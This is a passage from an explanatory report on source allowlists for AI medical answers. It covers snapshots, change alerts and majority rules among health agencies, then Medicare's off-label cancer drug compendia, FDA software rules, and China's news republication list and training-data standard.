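| Year | 6% |
| 5 years | 26% |
| 10 years | 43% |

Renewing the copies monthly makes the drawback negligible but also removes most of the protection. A curator who renewed them automatically on 1 December 2025 would have imported the new CDC text twelve days late. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to review the changes.

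Change alerts make that possible. Software can compare each listed page with its saved copy every day and alert the curator to any difference. On 19 November it would have flagged the CDC page within hours, and the curator could have kept the old copy in use while paediatricians reviewed the new one. But reviewing alerts takes time. A list of 5,000 pages that each change twice a year produces about 27 alerts a day, mostly for trivial edits, so a model would have to pick out the few edits that alter a conclusion.

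Such an alert does not catch a stale page, because the page does not change. In the spring of 2020, the curator would have received no alert while evidence for airborne spread accumulated elsewhere. The curator also needs an alert for when a page has stayed the same while new studies have appeared on its subject. A cruder option is an expiry date. For example, once a guideline passed Shekelle's three years, the agent would have to warn users about its age until someone rechecked it.

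Another remedy is to require several bodies to agree. If each of three agencies is wrong on 5% of questions and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on only

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of questions. But health agencies read the same studies and often follow one another. If three of those five percentage points are mistakes that all three agencies share, the figure rises to about 3.1%. In March 2020 the CDC also described Covid-19 as spreading mainly through droplets, so adding it to the WHO would not have corrected the answer.

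In 2025 the rule would have worked well. The AAP rejected the new CDC text immediately, and in December the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 recent studies and reaffirmed that vaccines don't cause autism. The WHO, which had been wrong in 2020, was now a useful check on the CDC. Many of the 30 states adopted the AAP's recommendations, so those states count as one opinion.

| What the agent relies on | Covid-19 in April 2020 | Autism and vaccines in December 2025 |
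|---|---|---|
| The live official page | Wrong | Wrong or contradictory |
| A snapshot from two months earlier | No help, since little was known | Right |
| An alert when the page changes | No alert | Alert on the first day |
| Two of three agencies | Probably wrong | Right |

The rule should require a majority instead of unanimity. If all three bodies had to agree before an agent could say that vaccines don't cause autism, HHS could have stopped the agent from saying so by rewriting one page.

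Holding changes back for review can do harm when a change is urgent, as when a regulator recalls a contaminated drug. An exception that let new safety warnings through at once would have admitted HHS's new text, because HHS presented it as a matter of vaccine safety. A safer exception would cover only notices that a reviewer can confirm in minutes, such as a recall that names the manufacturer and the batch numbers.

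## Source lists written into law in the United States and China

Governments publish trusted pages and can also decide by law whose publications count. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, relies on five reference works to decide whether to pay for many cancer treatments. In China, an official list names the outlets whose news other websites may republish.

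Researchers have studied Medicare's list much more than the other. It has governed payments since 1994, long enough for them to measure how well its sources agree and how quickly those sources go out of date, and to identify who pays the experts behind them.

### How Medicare's list decides what to pay for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others. This off-label use is common in cancer care, where patients often have few options and companies don't seek approval for every combination of drug and tumour. *Reliability of Compendia Methods for Off-Label Oncology Indications* (Abernethy et al., 2009) cites an estimate that 50% to 75% of cancer drug use was off-label by 2005.

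Doctors consider whether an insurer will cover such a drug. *Compendia for coverage of off-label uses of drugs and biologics* (Abernethy, Hammond and colleagues, 2007) describes a survey of 310 oncologists, taken when bevacizumab was off-label for lung cancer. More than half planned to use it for that purpose as soon as they could be sure of payment.

In 1993 Congress required Medicare to cover an off-label use of a cancer drug if the use is supported by a recognised compendium, a reference work that summarises the evidence on drugs and recommends uses for them. The law named three compendia, two of which later stopped being published. The publisher of one named a successor, which has since come off the list as well. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore added three other compendia in 2008 and a fifth title in 2015. Noridian's *Determination of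 Approved and Accepted Off-label Drug Indications*, a guide from one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, still lists five.

The compendia rate evidence in different ways, so CMS's *Update to the List of Compendia as Authoritative Sources* (2015) translates their ratings into support or opposition.

| Compendium | On the list since | Counts as support | Counts as opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
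| AHFS Drug Information | The 1993 law | Supportive text | Unsupportive text |
| NCCN Compendium | June 2008 | Category 1 or 2A | Category 3 |
| DrugDex | June 2008 | Class I, IIa or IIb | Class III |
| Clinical Pharmacology | July 2008 | Supportive text | Unsupportive text |
| Lexi-Drugs | August 2015 | "Off-label", evidence level A | "Unsupported" |

OpenEvidence licenses the guidelines of NCCN, an alliance of cancer centres, and Lexi-Drugs belongs to Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate. So the same few organisations supply both Medicare's list and the medical AI tools.

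If S is the number of compendia that support a use and O the number that oppose it, the compendia qualify the use for payment when

S ≥ 1 and O = 0

A favourable entry in one compendium is enough for payment, unless another compendium advises against the use. Oncology News International reported that NCCN recommended bevacizumab for breast cancer, DrugDex advised against it, and two other compendia didn't mention it. Under the present rule, DrugDex's objection would have blocked payment despite NCCN's recommendation for as long as the use was off-label.

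A compendium that doesn't mention a use counts neither for nor against coverage. Several editors told Abernethy's team that they preferred to leave out a use when the evidence was equivocal. Suppose four editors leave out a use because they think the evidence is too weak, while a fifth lists it. Medicare still pays. The rule therefore favours the most permissive compendium unless the editors of another one object in print.

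If no compendium supports a use, a Medicare contractor can still accept it based on published research. CMS restricts this research to 26 named journals, including NEJM, *The Lancet* and NCCN's own journal, so the fallback is a second allowlist. CMS also excludes conference abstracts, drug companies' in-house publications and journal supplements funded by interested parties. The contractor has to judge whether the patients, the drug combination and the study design fit the case. A new treatment can therefore qualify before any compendium supports it, but research in those journals can't override a compendium's explicit objection.

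### Getting onto the list and staying there

A publisher that wants Medicare to recognise its compendium sends CMS a written request. CMS considers requests once a year, takes public comments and publishes a decision within 90 days after the comment period ends. It approved Wolters Kluwer's request in 2015 (*Wolters Kluwer Lexi-Drugs®*, 2015). CMS can also propose a change itself at any time.

CMS publishes its criteria in *Compendia 1861 (t)(2)*, which lists ten desirable characteristics that an advisory committee drew up in 2006. They include broad coverage, quick processing, a detailed description of the evidence behind every listing, and explicit labels for uses that are equivocal or not recommended. Such labels would address the problem of silent editors. But CMS treats the ten characteristics as guidance rather than requirements, and recognises that compendia may meet them in different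 ways.

Congress made two of these requirements compulsory in 2008. According to CMS, since January 2010 no compendium can be on the list without a publicly transparent process for evaluating treatments and identifying potential conflicts of interest. A publisher has to disclose its criteria, the evidence it considered, the people who took part, and the minutes and votes of their meetings. It has to disclose financial ties between the maker of the drug under review and those people, their spouses or their young children only if a member of the public asks.

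Four years after the rule took effect, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Drug Compendia Publishers Maintain Transparent Processes for Evaluating Anticancer Drug Therapies* (2014) found that all four publishers then on the list complied, but that nobody had asked any of them for conflict information in 2013. The law lets each publisher define a conflict. NCCN set its limit at $20,000 a year from one company or $50,000 in total, whereas the publishers of DrugDex and Clinical Pharmacology counted only stock worth at least $100,000 in a single company. A reviewer who received $60,000 in consulting fees from a drug maker in one year would have exceeded NCCN's limit but not theirs.

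### Little agreement and few citations

The advisory committee had early results from a research team led by Amy Abernethy, an oncologist at Duke University. The government had asked the team to compare six compendia, including some not yet on Medicare's list. The team chose 14 off-label combinations of a drug and a cancer, searched the medical literature on each and checked what the compendia said about it.

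DrugDex listed all 14 combinations, while the others listed between two and nine. Only two combinations were discussed in every compendium. A patient's coverage could therefore depend heavily on which compendia Medicare recognised.

In 2006, Abernethy and colleagues searched for studies of the drug gemcitabine in bladder cancer and found 43 published trials and 15 conference abstracts. No compendium cited more than seven of these, and one cited none. They repeated the search in 2008 and found another 25 published trials. DrugDex had gone from three citations to 11, but the other compendia had changed little or not at all. Those others cited nothing newer than 2001, although their documentation dated their latest update to 2008.

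In an editorial quoted by Healio (2010), the editor of the journal that published the study called the compendia "inconsistent, incomplete and out-of-date". The findings support that description of the compendia's references, but not necessarily of their advice, because Abernethy's team counted studies without grading them and didn't check whether the recommendations were right. The best evidence on gemcitabine came from a single large trial, which nearly every compendium cited. A compendium can reach a sound conclusion from one good trial and ignore 40 weaker ones. But in 2006 none of them cited the trial's long-term results, published the year before, which is harder to excuse.

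The test also covered only cancer drugs and followed only one combination over time. A later comparison suggests the disagreement is broader. Rothgeb, Beckett and Daoud (2022), in *Off-label use information in electronic drug information resources*, collected 584 off-label uses of the 50 most prescribed drugs in the United States from six references, four of them versions of titles on Medicare's list. They left out uses that a reference listed as ineffective or unproven. Of the 584 uses, 245 (42%) appeared in only one reference.

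If an insurer required four of these six references to list a use, only 73 of the 584 (12.5%) would qualify. Most of the missing entries are probably gaps in coverage rather than disagreements, but a majority rule treats both the same way. Requiring two of three health agencies to agree looked like a good safeguard against the CDC's rewritten vaccine page. However, a majority rule works best on questions that every listed source has answered.

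### Recommendations that outlast an approval

NCCN's guidelines, on which its compendium is based, are probably the most influential source on the list. They can be checked for outdated consensus because the FDA sometimes approves a cancer drug early, on preliminary evidence, and requires a further trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, the company usually withdraws the drug's approval for that use.

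*National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* (Cliff, Rome and colleagues, 2023) found 21 withdrawn uses of these drugs. Eight were still in the guidelines, although NCCN had updated each of those guidelines after the withdrawal. One was nivolumab for small cell lung cancer, which the guidelines still recommended two years after its maker withdrew the use in December 2020.

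Cliff and colleagues conclude that Medicare had to keep paying for such uses. Under CMS's own translation of the ratings, this applies to the six of the eight that were rated category 2A. The other two were rated 2B and 3, which don't count as support.

The NCCN panels may have had reasons to think that some patients still benefit from drugs whose approval was withdrawn, and they had dropped the other 13 uses. But the category 2A rating makes it hard to tell whether a panel kept a use after careful thought or out of habit, since it means only that the evidence is of a lower level and at least 85% of the panel agrees. Of the 315 uses in the study, 59% had this rating, including those of a lymphoma drug tested on 134 patients without a comparison group and another tested on thousands in several randomised trials.

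*Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether the top rating is more discriminating. It looked at whether trials had compared each new drug with the treatment patients would otherwise get, as judged by a German public body. A drug can look good against an outdated treatment without being any better than the current one. NCCN gave its top rating to 46% of uses tested against a suitable treatment and 40% of those tested against an unsuitable one, a difference that could be due to chance. It gave that rating to only 3% of uses tested without any comparison.

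The distinction hardly matters for Medicare, which counts both categories 1 and 2A as support. All but one of the 176 patient groups in the study fell into these two categories. Medicare would have covered these drugs anyway because the FDA had approved them, but the result suggests that once NCCN includes a drug, its rating seldom prevents payment.

### Payments to the experts

Drug companies have a stake in what the compendia recommend, and many of them have financial ties to the people who write NCCN's guidelines. *Financial Relationships With Industry Among National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Authors* (2016) checked 125 physicians on four NCCN panels against a federal database of industry payments. In 2014, 108 of them (86%) had at least one tie. They received an average of $10,011 in general payments, such as consulting fees and meals, and $236,066 in research funding.

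Only eight of the 125 exceeded NCCN's limits, but the limits don't count research funding, which is by far the larger sum. Leaving it out is arguably reasonable, because the money mostly pays for trials and doesn't go to the doctor personally. But it can still help a doctor's career, and a specialist whose research depends on one company may hesitate to criticise its drug.

According to the inspector general's report, 264 of 507 NCCN reviewers (52%) had disclosed potential conflicts in 2013. This figure presumably includes research funding and ties below the limits, because NCCN's policy would have excluded more than half its experts if all 264 had exceeded them.

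NCCN has become stricter with sitting panel members who exceed its limits on financial conflicts of interest. *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest policy* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024) tracked panels for the 20 most common cancers. In 2014 and 2015, more than 80% of members who appeared to exceed the limits stayed for at least another full year. From 2017 to 2020, 47% did, compared with 89% of other members. The change followed published criticism in 2016, which suggests that outside scrutiny worked better than the right to request information, a right nobody had used in 2013.

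The researchers saw no similar improvement in recruitment. Among members who joined in the later years of the study, 18 of 330 (5.5%) had apparently exceeded the limits in the year before they joined, up from 5 of 185 (2.7%) among those who joined earlier. These numbers are small, and NCCN says about half of the apparent violations are due to errors in the payments database.

None of these studies shows that money changed a recommendation. Researchers could check this by comparing how panel members with and without ties to a company voted on its drugs. The disclosure rules should make that possible if the published voting records name individual members.

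UNC School of Public Health's *Researchers question process for reviewing coverage of ‘off label’ cancer drug use* describes a proposal by other researchers to replace the five inconsistent, subscription-based references with one rigorous, free reference run by the FDA or a public-private body. The most permissive publisher would lose its advantage, and five editorial teams would no longer review the same trials. But companies and politicians would have only one reference to pressure.

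### The FDA and the sources behind medical software

US law also gives some weight to the type of source a medical AI tool uses. The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean a review before sale. A 2016 law exempts certain software that helps health professionals make decisions, and one of its conditions concerns the information the software uses. The law gives peer-reviewed studies and clinical practice guidelines as examples. In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this to include other information verified to a similar standard. It replaced that guidance with a more permissive version in January 2026, but the condition in the law still applies. The FDA keeps no list of approved journals. Good sources aren't enough to qualify for the exemption, because the professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and software that analyses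 medical images is excluded. A company that sells an AI tool to doctors thus has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to build it on guidelines and journals and to show its citations.

### China's list of news that websites may republish

China's republication list is much stricter than anything in US law. Under rules that took effect in 2017, a website that republishes news may take it only from outlets the state has approved for that purpose. The rules define news to include reports and commentary on politics, the economy, military affairs, diplomacy and other public matters. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the list.

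In October 2021 the regulator expanded the list from the 340 outlets on the 2016 version to 1,358. The new version covers central and local news organisations, trade publications, government departments' information channels and, for the first time, social media accounts and apps.

Caixin, which had been on the 2016 list, was missing. It is one of China's best-known business news publishers, with a reputation for investigative work, including its reporting from Wuhan early in the Covid-19 outbreak. The regulator said it had added outlets with the correct political direction and a good record, and removed those that no longer qualified, performed poorly or lacked influence. It didn't say which reason applied to Caixin, though a lack of influence seems implausible.

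Caixin could still publish on its own site and app, but it lost the news portals and aggregators where many people might have come across its work. The list therefore limits an outlet's reach without closing it down.

The expansion to 1,358 outlets may add less variety than it appears to, because listed outlets often carry the same report from the state news agency Xinhua. Repetition of this kind swayed models in the experiment with invented facts. An AI agent that searches Chinese news portals would also find little of Caixin's reporting, even if its developer had never heard of the list.

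### A 5% limit for training data

China also has a standard for the data that companies use to train generative AI. A technical committee issued the first version in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a government review before launch, so developers have a strong reason to follow it.

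Before collecting data from a source, a developer has to check a sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is unlawful or "harmful", the developer should not use the source. The prohibited categories include material that promotes violence or ethnic hatred, as well as material that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image.

The standard names no approved outlets. Each developer applies the threshold and in effect compiles its own blocklist, which outsiders don't see. Because the limit applies to whole sources, it can exclude a lot of acceptable text. If 600 of an archive's 10,000 articles fall into a prohibited category, the archive is over the limit at 6%, and the developer loses the other 9,400 articles too. With 400 such articles, the archive would pass, though the developer would still have to filter them out.

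A threshold for each source is a reasonable way to screen for content such as violence, since a site with a lot of it in a sample probably has more elsewhere. But the Chinese limit doesn't measure accuracy. A truthful history of a political protest could count towards the 5%, while a page with the wrong boiling point for a chemical would not.

### Who judges the content

| | Medicare's compendia | China's republication list | China's training-data standard |
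|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide which off-label cancer drugs to pay for | Control whose news other sites carry | Keep prohibited content out of AI models |
| Published criteria | Ten characteristics and two legal requirements | Broad political and performance standards | A 5% limit and categories of prohibited content |
| How to challenge a decision | Yearly requests with public comment; journal evidence where compendia are silent | No dedicated procedure known | No role for the excluded source |
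| Who judges the content | Private publishers | The internet regulator | The developer, by the state's categories |

The two governments' lists also differ in whether unlisted sources may be used. An American doctor can still prescribe what an unlisted compendium recommends, though the patient may have to pay, while a Chinese portal breaks the rules if it republishes news from an unlisted outlet, even if the report is accurate.

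Medicare's compendia are fairly independent of the government, which neither employs their publishers nor pays them for this work. But CMS can propose removing a compendium from the list, and it belongs to HHS, the department whose appointees had the CDC's vaccine page rewritten. The health secretary can also declare an off-label use medically inappropriate even if the compendia support it. HHS can't rewrite an entry in DrugDex or NCCN's guidelines, though, and if it overruled one, doctors could still compare its decision with the publisher's original recommendation.
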